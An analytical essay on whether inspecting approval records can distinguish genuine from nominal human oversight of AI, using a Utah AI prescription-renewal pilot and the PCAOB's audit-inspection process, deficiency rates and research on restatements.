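# Can documentation inspections tell real human oversight of AI from nominal oversight?

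## What nominal oversight is and how an audit inspection works

Human oversight of AI means that a person examines an AI system's outputs or actions and has the power to change or stop them. Laws and company policies require it for many decisions that affect people's health, money or liberty. The usual proof that it took place is a record with a name, a date and an approval. Financial auditing has relied on such records for much longer. Auditors keep files of their work, and for more than twenty years an American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has read a selection of those files to judge whether the auditors did enough to justify their conclusions. Its experience bears directly on whether an outsider reading a record can tell a real review from one that exists only on paper.

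A pilot program in Utah gives an example of such a record for AI. Under the state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. It checks the patient's identity and current prescription, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health, then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah must review each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. Suppose one of these physicians, Dr. Lee, approves a blood-pressure drug for the fortieth patient. What does the approval prove?

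The approval record proves that somebody using Dr. Lee's account marked the case as approved at a certain time. It would contain the same name and time whether Dr. Lee never looked at the patient's answers or read them closely and would have stopped the renewal if they had revealed a dangerous combination of drugs.

Agreement statistics also cannot show whether oversight is real. Doctronic must send the state a monthly report that includes how often physicians agreed with the AI. A second Utah pilot, which the company Legion runs for psychiatric medicines, uses the agreement rate to test the AI. The Utah Department of Commerce requires agreement above 98 percent on the first 250 requests, which a physician reviews before the prescription goes out, and above 99 percent on the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards. The AI would therefore fail the first phase if a careful physician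 found as few as five bad renewals, but pass with perfect agreement if a physician approved all 250 unread. The rate measures the AI only if physicians really review the requests. More people will soon have to interpret figures like these, because in October 2026 the state added further clinical AI pilots and brought in third-party evaluators, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements*.

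### Four kinds of nominal oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when its risks call for it. They consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. An approval record shows that an activity took place, or appears to have, but it contains no direct evidence of whether oversight met this demanding standard.

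Nominal oversight is oversight that exists on record but would not catch or correct errors. It has four kinds.

| Kind | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent review | No review took place, and there is no record of one | A clinic's policy promises that a physician will check every renewal, but a drug goes to the pharmacy with no approval on file |
| Fabricated review | The record shows a review that never took place | An assistant logs in as Dr. Lee and approves forty renewals while Dr. Lee is on leave |
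| Perfunctory review | A person opened the case and approved it without examining it | Dr. Lee opens each case and clicks "approve" without reading the patient's answers |
| Powerless review | A person examined the case but lacked the authority, time or information to change the result | Dr. Lee suspects a drug interaction but cannot see the patient's other prescriptions or hold the renewal |

Absent review is nominal because the oversight exists in a policy or program description but not in the individual case. It is the easiest kind to find, since an inspector can compare the list of cases with the list of approvals. Sometimes the absence is an open part of the program's design, as when renewals outside a sample go unreviewed. The consumer group Public Citizen, in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), objected to pilots that begin with physician review of an initial subset of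 cases and then move toward independent AI action, so that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

The other three kinds are harder to detect because each can leave the same record as a careful review, such as "Dr. Lee, approved, 10:42." That record is false if the review was fabricated, and misleading if the review was perfunctory, since Dr. Lee did approve the case but without examining it carefully. In a powerless review, the reviewer may have done the job conscientiously. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. They add that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognize a problem and have the control to act on it.

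Perfunctory review and powerless review can be hard to tell apart. A physician who has to clear four hundred cases in a day may skim all of them because of the workload. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy, because a new reviewer would do no better under the same workload.

### Audits, audit files and the PCAOB

A company whose shares trade on an American exchange publishes annual financial statements showing its revenue, profits, debts and so on. Investors cannot check these figures themselves, so the law requires an audit. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021), the audit profession's own explanation, describes auditors as independent accountants who examine the evidence behind the amounts "on a test basis", meaning that they check a sample. They then give a written opinion on whether the statements are fair in all material respects, meaning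 free of errors large enough to matter to investors. For larger companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on internal controls, the company's procedures for keeping errors out of its accounts. If a company later has to correct published statements, the correction is called a restatement.

The auditor's opinion takes up a few pages and is supported by the audit file, the working papers in which the auditor records procedures, evidence, conclusions and reviews. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* sets the documentation rules for audits of public companies. Suppose an auditor tests sales by pulling every fortieth invoice, starting with number 452. The file must identify the source of the invoices, the starting point and the interval, which is enough for someone outside the audit to pull the same invoices. The file must also include information that contradicts the auditor's final conclusions and any disagreement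 within the team about significant matters.

A sign-off is a dated mark by which a named person attests that they did or reviewed a piece of work. Audit files contain many sign-offs because the standard requires the file to "clearly demonstrate that the work was in fact performed" and to identify who did it, who reviewed it and when they reviewed it. The test is whether an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit could understand from the file what the team did, found and concluded. Dr. Lee's approval would fail that test because it shows who approved and when, but not what Dr. Lee examined.

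Even so, the audit standard has a weakness that more detail can't fix, because the people whose work is being inspected write the file. A sign-off is their own statement about themselves. AS 1215 requires the reviewer's name and the date of the review, but not how long the review took or what the reviewer asked.

Before 2002, American audit firms largely policed one another. The profession had run a system of peer review since the 1970s, according to *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, a study that uses confidential inspection data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). In response to accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and elsewhere, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which transferred oversight of public-company auditors from the profession to the newly created PCAOB.

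Every year, the PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies. It inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. More than 1,600 firms worldwide are registered with it, according to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025). In 2024, it inspected 171 firms that audit public companies and reviewed portions of more than 800 of those audits, according to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

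### The parallel with AI review

In an audit, the auditor checks the company and an inspector reads the auditor's file. In AI oversight, the reviewer checks the AI system and an inspector would read the reviewer's record. Both inspectors judge the checker's work, mainly from what the checker wrote down. They don't directly check what the public cares about, which is whether the accounts are right or the patient got a safe drug.

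The review of staff work within an audit is an even closer match. Junior staff do much of the testing, and a more senior auditor reads their working papers and signs them. The senior auditor is in much the same position as Dr. Lee, because someone else has produced the work, it usually looks fine, and the reviewer can glance at it, sign, and move on to the next item.

An inspector of AI review has far less to read per decision than an audit inspector does. An audit takes a team and produces a thick file, while a physician may spend a minute on a renewal and leave one line. But the inspector of AI review may be able to examine the underlying case more directly. Doctronic's agreement with Utah provides that every decision point in the AI system will be logged and available for review. If the logs also preserve the patient's answers, an inspector could read the case that Dr. Lee read and judge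 it independently. PCAOB inspectors mostly cannot do this with a company's accounts.

### A PCAOB inspection, step by step

The inspection team first chooses which audits to examine and which parts of them. The firm "has no opportunity to limit or influence" the choice, according to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*. The team selects most audits for risk, because a material error seems more likely or the accounting is difficult. It selects some at random so that firms can't predict which audits will be inspected. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) gives a typical mix. Of 64 audits, inspectors picked 48 for risk and 12 at random, and a team that studies current topics across several firms picked the other 4.

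At this stage the inspectors can see the firm's client list, public information about those companies and the firm's past results. They cannot see the quality of the audits they leave out, and the PCAOB warns that its selections are not a representative sample. They also do not examine every part of the audits they pick. In a survey, partners at large firms said they could not predict which of their audits the PCAOB would choose. *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* cites this as evidence that teams cannot improve a particular audit in anticipation of an inspection. The areas inspectors will examine within an audit are easier to predict. At Deloitte, they looked at revenue in 51 of 64 audits in 2025 and 43 of 63 in 2024.

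Next, PCAOB staff tell the firm when they plan to carry out the inspection and request information about its public-company audits, the people who performed them and its quality controls, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2019). At this stage, inspectors see only what the firm sends. They cannot watch the audit because it is over. For a company whose financial year ended in December 2024, the usual inspection season ran from April to August 2025. Inspectors also cannot see how the firm prepares after it gets notice, though the audit file should already be final by then. The standard gives auditors 14 days after the report to assemble the file, and later additions must carry a date, a name and a reason.

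Fieldwork lasts about a week, ranging from four working days to two weeks, and usually takes place at the audit firm's office. The inspectors are former auditors with an average of 12 years in public practice, according to *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*. The PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, a Board member's account of inspections observed in person, calls the work "intense and professional". For each area they choose, inspectors read the working papers and interview the people who did the audit.

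Inspectors see most at this stage, when they can follow a conclusion back to the evidence in the file, notice that a sample was too small, and ask a partner to explain a judgment. An interview can expose a reviewer who doesn't know what is in the papers. But when it takes place months after the review, an honest reviewer may have forgotten the papers and a careless one may have read up on them.

Inspectors cannot check the file against the company's own records. According to the PCAOB's report on Deloitte, they have only the information the auditor kept and the company's public disclosures, without "direct access to the issuer's management, underlying books and records" ("issuer" is the legal term for the company). If the file contains a copy of an invoice and a note that it matches the ledger, an inspector can read both but cannot see the ledger. The one exception to the rule against contact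 with the company is that inspectors may interview the chair of its audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the audit. In 2020 they spoke to nearly 300 chairs. These interviews cover how the auditor dealt with the committee and do not give inspectors access to the books.

When inspectors suspect a deficiency, they first discuss it with the firm and may read more documents. If they still suspect one, they describe the problem in a written comment form, and the firm may reply in writing. The reply can include evidence the inspectors had missed, and *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* treats these repeated chances to respond as a reason to trust the findings that remain. That seems right, but these chances to respond don't reveal problems the inspectors overlook, because a firm has no reason to volunteer them.

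The exchange also shows that the documentation rules cast more doubt on missing records than on false ones. If an auditor learns after the file's deadline that a procedure may not have been performed, the standard requires persuasive evidence that it was, and "oral explanation alone" does not count. Work that nobody recorded can therefore look as if it was never done. A record of work that nobody did raises no such automatic suspicion, so an inspector has to find a contradiction in the file or the interviews to detect it.

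Once the replies are in, staff write a draft report. It goes through internal review and then to the firm, whose written response generally becomes part of the final version. A majority of the PCAOB's Board must vote for the report to make it final. A firm that still disagrees can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of the stock markets, for a review before publication. The PCAOB gets no new view of the company during these stages, and the Board works from what the inspection team has told it. The Board's vote does not decide whether anyone broke the law. The PCAOB has a separate enforcement program for that, and inspectors can refer cases to it.

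The published report is Part I. Its most serious section, Part I.A, lists audits in which the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion when it issued the report. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026), three of Deloitte's 64 audits appeared there in 2025, and the share across the four largest firms fell from 26 percent in 2023 to 8 percent in 2025. Part I.B covers other breaches of the PCAOB's rules and standards, and Part I.C covers the auditor's independence from its client. The published report uses labels such as "Issuer A" in place of company names.

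Deloitte's Issuer A, a consumer goods company, illustrates a Part I.A deficiency. Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that certain business units used to record revenue, and one of its samples was too small. It therefore lacked enough evidence to say that the revenue was right, but the finding does not establish that the revenue was wrong. The inspectors cannot go back to the company to find out more, so the audit firm has to. It may perform further tests, tell the company's management that the statements need changes, or take steps to stop investors from relying on the old opinion. So even when an inspection ends in a restatement, the inspected firm or its client has done the checking against the books.

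Part II of the report holds criticisms of the firm's quality control, the system by which it trains, assigns, supervises and rewards its people. To assess this system, inspectors can look beyond individual audit files by interviewing the firm's leaders, reading internal reports, sampling partners' personnel files and comparing their own findings with those of the firm's internal inspectors. The public sees almost none of Part II, because by law it stays confidential if the firm fixes the problems to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months. A reader of Part I can therefore learn that a reviewer missed a gap in the evidence, but usually not whether the PCAOB blamed workload, pay or supervision.

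The inspection procedure may change. In August, the PCAOB (2026) posted slides from meetings with an outside advisory group, the Inspections Modernization Council. In the slides, PCAOB staff suggest giving more weight to firms' quality control, replacing Parts I.A, I.B and I.C with a severity scale, and eventually letting an AI system make the first pass through an inspection, with a "human in the loop for follow-up and finalization". An inspector would then be approving an AI's reading of an auditor's file, and would leave the same kind of approval record as Dr. Lee's. Staff prepared the slides for discussion, and the Board has not adopted the proposals.

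## What deficiency rates measure

The most often quoted figure from PCAOB inspections is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits with at least one Part I.A deficiency. Across all inspected firms, it rose from 29 percent in 2020 to 34 percent in 2021. In 2022, it reached 40 percent of 710 audits by 157 firms (PCAOB, 2023). It rose again to 46 percent of about 790 audits in 2023, then fell to 39 percent of about 800 in 2024. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that PCAOB staff saw continued improvement across a broad range of firms in 2025.

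That average combines firms with very different rates. In 2024 the rate was 20 percent at the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) but 61 percent at small firms outside the global networks, according to the PCAOB. Inspectors visit most small firms only once every three years, so the all-firm rate can change simply because they inspected a different set of firms.

Comparisons are steadier for the largest firms because inspectors return to them every year. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the number of deficient audits at each firm.

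| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PwC | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| Big Four together | 59 of 230 (26%) | 50 of 255 (20%) | 20 of 256 (8%) |
| BDO | 25 of 29 (86%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
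| Grant Thornton | 15 of 28 (54%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |

The Big Four's combined deficiency rate rose from 12 percent in 2020 to 16 percent in 2021 and 26 percent in 2022, according to *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Ho, 2025).

The PCAOB inspects audits of brokerage firms under a separate program, so the deficiency rates for these audits don't belong in the same series as the rates for public companies. Its staff found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75 percent in 2024, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). King & Spalding's *PCAOB Publishes Annual Report on Broker-Dealer Audits* (2026) reports that the 2025 figure covers 103 audits by 61 firms.

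### Why the rate is not the share of bad audits

Inspectors would have to pick audits at random, read them in full and always apply the same standard for a deficiency rate of 39 percent to mean that 39 percent of American audits are deficient.

An invented example shows how much the selection of audits can affect the deficiency rate. Suppose a firm performs 1,000 audits. One hundred are high-risk, and 40 of those are deficient. Of the other 900, 90 are deficient, so 13 percent of all the audits are deficient. If inspectors pick 48 high-risk audits and 12 at random from the whole firm, they can expect a deficiency rate of about 35 percent. If they pick 30 high-risk audits and 30 at random the following year, the expected rate drops to about 27 percent, although no auditor has done anything differently.

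The effect of selecting audits for risk varies too much from year to year for readers to correct for it. In 2024 the PCAOB's staff expected 37 percent of the audits picked for risk to appear in Part I.A, compared with 19 percent of those picked at random. A year earlier the figures were 40 and 39 percent.

Inspecting randomly chosen audits could in principle reveal the true share that are deficient. In 2015 James Doty, then the PCAOB's chair, asked whether some randomization would support better inferences about how pervasive deficiencies are (Whitehouse 2015). The PCAOB now picks some audits at random every year, but 12 at a large firm are too few to estimate the share reliably. Even if a fifth of the firm's audits were deficient and inspectors never missed a deficiency, 12 random picks would include no deficient audit about 7 percent of the time.

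The PCAOB keeps the details of its risk-based selection confidential. Aobdia, Li and colleagues studied it indirectly in *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process*, in *Management Science*. The SEC logs the internet addresses from which people open companies' filings on its website, and some of those addresses belong to the PCAOB. The researchers used the logs to see which companies PCAOB staff looked up between 2007 and 2016, in a dataset of 46,101 observations, each covering one company in one year.

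*Peeking behind the PCAOB's curtain* (George Mason University, 2025) then checked that these searches were related to inspections. Searches for the clients of small audit firms were 61 to 132 percent higher in years when the PCAOB inspected the firm. The researchers also took the names of 40 KPMG clients on the PCAOB's inspection list from the transcripts of a criminal trial over leaked selections.

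PCAOB staff searched most for large companies and for companies with visible signs of trouble, such as a restatement, a change of auditor or the departure of the chief financial officer. A change of chief executive made little difference. The researchers used only public data to build a model to predict which Big Four audits the PCAOB would inspect. Given one inspected and one uninspected KPMG audit from 2016, the model ranked the inspected one higher about 96 percent of the time. Partners at large firms had said in a survey that they couldn't predict the PCAOB's choices. Both findings can be true, because the PCAOB inspects so few audits that even a good ranking produces many false alarms.

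Aobdia and colleagues criticize the PCAOB for relying too heavily on conspicuous events that already signal a poor audit. The inspections inferred by their model were not associated with later restatements. The researchers also compared two ways of predicting which companies' accounts would prove misstated. A model using past public data ranked a misstated company above a sound one 61 percent of the time. The PCAOB's search activity did so 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The PCAOB could therefore have chosen audits to inspect somewhat better, but neither method was good at finding misstatements.

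If inspectors choose audits that show visible signs of trouble, the deficiency rate depends partly on how common those signs were that year. The rate also covers only a small share of audits. In 2025, inspectors reviewed 64 of EY's audits, about 4 percent of the firm's total.

Picking risky audits tends to push the rate up, but reading only parts of them pushes it down, because inspectors can't find a deficiency in a section they never open. The sections they normally skip evidently contain some serious problems. Every year inspectors open some sections they have seldom examined, often routine ones such as accruals or expenses. The PCAOB's staff found deficiencies in 14 percent of these sections in 2022, 15 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024, and expected all of these deficiencies to appear in Part I.A.

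The standard for a finding can also change, because inspectors must judge whether the auditor had "sufficient" evidence, and reasonable people can disagree about what is sufficient. Among randomly selected audits, the share with a deficiency of any kind rose from 67 percent in 2023 to 76 percent in 2024, while the share expected in Part I.A fell from 39 to 19 percent. These figures are consistent with auditors making more small mistakes and fewer large ones, but also with PCAOB staff becoming more willing to treat a given mistake as small.

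### The fall in 2025

Inspectors found deficiencies in 18 of 64 EY audits in 2024 and 3 of 64 in 2025, a drop large enough to make a good test of what a falling rate can show. If all 128 audits were split at random into two groups of 64, the 21 deficient ones would divide at least as unevenly as 18 and 3, in either direction, about once in 1,800 times by Fisher's exact test.

EY stands out partly because its fall was the largest of the four, which makes its result look stronger than it is. Multiplying the probability by four to allow for this still gives only 0.002. The same test gives about 0.0001 for the Big Four together. None of the other three firms' falls would be significant at the usual 5 percent level on its own.

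Luck is therefore a poor explanation for EY's result. A change in the selection mix does not explain it either. In both years, inspectors reviewed 64 EY audits and chose 48 of them for risk, according to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026). They also examined revenue about as often, in 44 audits in 2024 and 42 in 2025, but the number with revenue deficiencies fell from nine to one. Even so, the PCAOB warns that results are not necessarily comparable from year to year, and the 48 audits chosen for risk could have been easier ones in 2025.

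Three explanations remain for the drop from 18 to 3: EY's auditors may have done better work, they may have documented the same work better, or inspectors may have become more lenient. No significance test on those numbers can distinguish between these explanations, because each would produce the same drop.

#### The case for leniency

George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, argues on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the results deserve skepticism. In 2025, the House passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the Board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff substantially. By Kramer's calculation, the trend since 2022 pointed to a Big Four rate of 17 percent in 2025, or 14 percent if the trend starts in 2023. He would have expected progress to slow as the rate approached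 zero, but it sped up.

Kramer also points to the dates on the reports. All four reports on the 2024 inspections have the same date. Of the reports on the 2025 inspections, Deloitte's and KPMG's are dated May 21, 2026, PwC's June 12, and EY's July 22. The PCAOB (2026) published these four together on August 13. Audit firms can contest a draft report before the Board approves it, and Kramer suspects that the later dates reflect challenges that led the Board to remove findings. The PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, and Kramer says that neither body has clarified whether the two officials stepped aside from decisions about EY's report.

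Kramer admits that this account builds one speculation on another, because the law keeps drafts and firms' objections confidential. When Kramer's article appeared, the PCAOB had published no analysis of such a large improvement, which Kramer found odd. Its staff later issued a report on the 2025 inspections, in October.

Two other changes suggest a less assertive regulator, though neither shows that an inspector let a weak audit pass. The PCAOB completed 37 enforcement actions in 2025, 27 percent fewer than the year before (Cornerstone Research, *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*). In August 2026 it was planning to close the office that represents investors' interests (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

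#### The case for real improvement

EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, including wider use of AI and a redesign of work so that teams concentrate on difficult judgments, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The profession's Center for Audit Quality, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), sees the lower rates as evidence that firms are fixing problems identified in earlier inspections. Both are interested parties, but in 2025, before most of the current Board members took office, the PCAOB's staff credited the 2024 improvement partly to similar efforts: more in-person work, more training for junior staff, and closer supervision and review.

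The decline also began before the change of Board. The Big Four's rate fell from 26 to 20 percent in 2024, when the PCAOB's leaders were publicly demanding better work. Those leaders also had a reason to welcome the fall, which the PCAOB presented as a result of their efforts. A rate of 8 percent is also less surprising given that the rate was 12 percent in 2020. Deloitte's rate in 2020 was 4 percent, slightly lower than its rate in 2025.

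The timing counts strongly against the theory that the new Board removed findings. Ho reported that on September 25, 2025, George Botic, then the acting chair, said preliminary results already showed lower rates at the six largest firms. A week later, EY predicted a rate below 10 percent, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025). That rate would mean at most 6 deficient audits out of 64. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, did not take office until February 2026. If EY's forecast was accurate, the new Board could have removed at most three findings, but the number fell by 15 from 2024.

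Inspectors could still have been more lenient earlier, during the inspections themselves. They did most of this work in the spring and summer of 2025, when the PCAOB's survival was in question, and they could have given firms the benefit of the doubt more often without being told to. Stricter inspection could also explain the earlier rise in rates, which the PCAOB blamed on the pandemic. The Big Four's rate more than doubled between 2020 and 2022. Erica Williams became chair in 2022 and, in July 2023, called the findings of the 2022 inspections "absolutely unacceptable".

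Evidence from other countries suggests that the recent fall has an American cause. A 2025 survey by the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators found that the share of inspected audits with at least one finding had continued a rise that began after 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. Many of the firms in that survey belong to the same global networks as the largest American firms. But EY's investment in its American practice and the pressure on the PCAOB are both American causes, so the comparison does not distinguish between them.

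The firms seem likely to have changed somewhat, because the decline began early and reached many of them. It is harder to judge how much of the change was in the audits themselves and how much was in their documentation. *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth*, a working paper released by the PCAOB, found that extra effort before an inspection improved clients' financial reporting only at firms whose own internal inspections were effective. At other firms, the extra effort probably went into excessive documentation.

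Future rates may not settle the matter, because the PCAOB's proposed shift toward inspecting firms' quality control would change what it measures. Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* that Logothetis has outlined plans for an overhaul, and the Center for Audit Quality's *Audit Insider* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's draft strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 includes the shift. A new measure might be more useful, but it would break the data series just when a few more comparable years could show whether the low rates last.

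### What a falling rate would mean for AI oversight

Suppose Utah appoints an inspector to read the records of 64 prescription renewals that physicians have approved. The inspector marks a record as deficient if it doesn't show what the physician examined, and finds 18 deficient records in the first year and 3 in the second. The number may have fallen because the physicians started to review more carefully, because the company added a template that writes "checked answers and current medicines" on every approval, or because the inspector came to accept short notes after a year of reading them.

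This inspector could rule out some explanations more easily than the PCAOB can. Reading a renewal takes minutes, so a random sample of 500 is practical. If 5 percent of the records were deficient, the sample would estimate the rate to within about two percentage points, without the distortion that risk-based selection introduces. To check for growing leniency, a colleague could remove the dates from some of the first year's records and mix them in with the second year's. If the inspector now passed records that had failed a year earlier, the standard would have become more lenient.

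A falling deficiency rate is most informative about absent review, because inspectors can check every renewal for a matching approval without judging whether a note is good enough. Even then, staff could fabricate the missing approvals. For perfunctory review, a falling rate based on the notes would show only that the notes had improved. To learn whether Dr. Lee read the patient's answers before approving the drug, the inspector would need evidence beyond what Dr. Lee wrote.

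## Whether inspection findings predict restatements

Restatements give audit researchers an important source of evidence that the auditor did not write. When a company restates its accounts, it shows that the auditor approved wrong figures. If inspection findings provide information about the accounts and not just about the audit file, companies whose audits inspectors faulted should restate more often than companies whose audits passed.

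The PCAOB's public reports can't show whether inspection findings predict restatements because they leave out the companies' names. Daniel Aobdia's working paper, *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, uses confidential PCAOB data that include the names. It covers 3,997 inspected audits for fiscal years 2003 to 2012. In 1,074 of them, or 27 percent, inspectors reported a finding that corresponds to today's Part I.A deficiency.

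Companies restated their accounts in 15 percent of the audits with a finding and 10 percent of the audits without one. These percentages cover restatements of any size due to an accounting error or fraud. The paper rounds them, so the numbers of audits below are approximate.

| | Accounts restated | Accounts not restated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 160 | 910 | 1,074 |
| No finding | 290 | 2,630 | 2,923 |

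The difference is statistically significant, and it held up when Aobdia adjusted for the PCAOB's preference for inspecting risky audits. But 85 percent of the audits with a finding never led to a restatement. Inspectors had also found no deficiency in nearly two-thirds of the audits whose accounts were later restated.

Aobdia's paper states that a restatement raises the probability of a finding by 11 percent, which must mean percentage points. Inspectors reported a finding in about 36 percent of the audits with restated accounts and 26 percent of the others, a gap of 10 points. The gap is 11 points in Aobdia's statistical model, which adjusts for company size, debt, growth and other factors. A relative increase of 11 percent would have produced a gap of only about 3 points.

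### What a finding does to the odds

Aobdia's figure is the chance that an audit has an inspection finding, given a restatement. An investor reading an inspection report needs to know the reverse, the chance of a restatement given a finding. An example with 1,000 inspected audits shows how to convert one into the other.

Assume that companies restate the accounts in 100 of the 1,000 cases, slightly below the 11 percent in Aobdia's sample. Assume also that inspectors report a finding in 270, the same rate as in the sample, and that a finding is exactly 11 percentage points more likely when the accounts are later restated. Inspectors would then report a finding in 37 of the 100 audits with restated accounts and in 233 of the other 900.

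Of the 270 audits with a finding, 37 end in a restatement, or about 14 percent. Of the 730 audits without a finding, 63 do, or about 9 percent. An investor who started with a 10 percent estimate should raise it to 14 percent after a finding and lower it to 9 percent after a clean inspection. The rates in Aobdia's actual sample are nearly the same, at 15 and 10 percent.

The example also assumes that a figure from a model with many adjustments applies to a simple comparison of two groups, and that inspectors still work as they did in 2003 to 2012. The result depends most on the starting chance of a restatement. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) find in *The State of Audit Quality* that companies now make major restatements, which tell investors not to rely on the old figures, for only 1 to 2 percent of annual accounts. If the starting chance is 2 percent and everything else stays the same,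 a finding raises it to 2.8 percent.

### Why the link is weak

Even if inspections were perfect, their findings would not closely match restatements. An auditor who skips a necessary test has done a deficient audit whether or not the accounts contain an error. A restatement requires the company to make an error, the auditor to miss it and somebody to discover it afterwards. In practice, inspectors also read only parts of each audit.

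Aobdia also tested other public signs of a poor audit. A company that reports a very small profit may have adjusted its figures to avoid a loss, and audits of such companies were about 7 percentage points more likely to have a finding. Unusually large accruals, the part of profit that comes from accounting entries rather than cash, made less difference.

Auditors issue a going-concern opinion when they doubt that a company will survive the coming year. When an auditor gave this warning and the company did not go bankrupt the next year, a finding was 16 points more likely. This was the strongest sign of a finding, and it was unexpected. Many researchers had treated these warnings as a mark of a good auditor, because companies press their auditors not to give them. Aobdia suggests that some auditors do less work once a warning protects them against lawsuits, though failing companies may also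 have accounting systems that are hard to audit.

According to the paper, the public signs together explain between 6 and 15 percent of the findings. These percentages measure how well the signs rank audits. Given one audit with a finding and one without, the signs alone rank the one with the finding as more suspect 57.6 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so the signs cover 15 percent of the distance from guessing to a perfect ranking. Basic facts, such as the company's size and whether a Big Four firm audited it, do slightly better alone, at 58.6 percent. Adding the signs to those facts raises this to 61.3 percent, about another 6 percent of the distance.

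The published version, *Do practitioner assessments agree with academic proxies for audit quality?* (Aobdia, 2019), adds confidential results from large audit firms' internal inspections, in which the firms' own staff review selected audits. Of 15 academic measures of audit quality, three (restatements, small profits and audit fees) were associated with both the PCAOB's findings and the firms' own. Seven were associated with only one of the two, and five with neither.

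Because the two groups of inspectors have different employers and different reasons to be strict, their agreement on restatements makes it less likely that the link is a quirk of the PCAOB's methods. They are not fully independent, though, since both judge completed audits. Aobdia and Petacchi's *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* found that audit teams can also often predict internal inspections and put extra effort into the audits they expect to be inspected.

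In *Measuring Audit Quality*, Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng used a different standard, the failings that regulators and investors alleged against auditors in enforcement cases and lawsuits. Restatements were the only measure that consistently predicted all six of the most common allegations. This evidence is partly circular, because a restatement can prompt a lawsuit.

Aobdia's comparison has a similar problem, because an inspection can cause a restatement. After the PCAOB's 2013 inspection of PwC, four companies restated their accounts and PwC revised five opinions on internal controls, according to Compliance Week. Between August 2004 and July 2021, PCAOB inspectors found 4,412 deficient audits and uncovered 233 restatements, about 5 for every 100 deficient audits, according to an Audit Analytics count cited by Doxey and colleagues.

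That is as large as the gap between 15 and 10 percent in Aobdia's sample. The comparison is rough because the two sets of audits differ, but restatements that began with the inspection could account for much of the link. In those cases the inspectors helped investors by exposing a real error, but such cases don't show that a finding predicts other errors that nobody has found yet.

### Findings and later misstatements

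A better test of whether findings serve as a warning includes audits that were not inspected. *PCAOB inspection deficiencies and future financial reporting quality* (Constance, Lennox and Li, 2025) examined all of an audit firm's clients in the period after its inspection report came out. Firms with more deficiencies later had more misstatements among their clients. Inspectors had not reviewed most of those clients' audits, so restatements prompted by inspectors cannot easily explain the result.

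How well deficiencies predicted later misstatements depended heavily on their type. The most harmful was a failure to understand the client's accounting procedures or policies, which was the only type that predicted misstatements at the Big Four. At other firms, too little direct testing of the figures and poor assessment of whether the client would survive also predicted them.

This is a problem for the deficiency rate, which counts every deficient audit equally. For example, the small sample in Deloitte's audit of Issuer A looks more like a testing problem than a failure to understand the company, so on this evidence it would be little help in predicting misstatements at Deloitte's other clients. However, the Big Four firms get only one report each per year, so the data could fail to show a weak link between testing problems and misstatements.

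The earlier *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* (Gunny and Zhang, 2013) compared audit firms that the PCAOB inspects every year with those it inspects every three years. Among the smaller, triennially inspected firms, clients had larger abnormal accruals when their auditor's inspection report cited deficiencies, and were also more likely to restate when the deficiencies were serious. Among the larger, annually inspected firms, the results conflicted, and the reports did not distinguish better auditors from worse ones.

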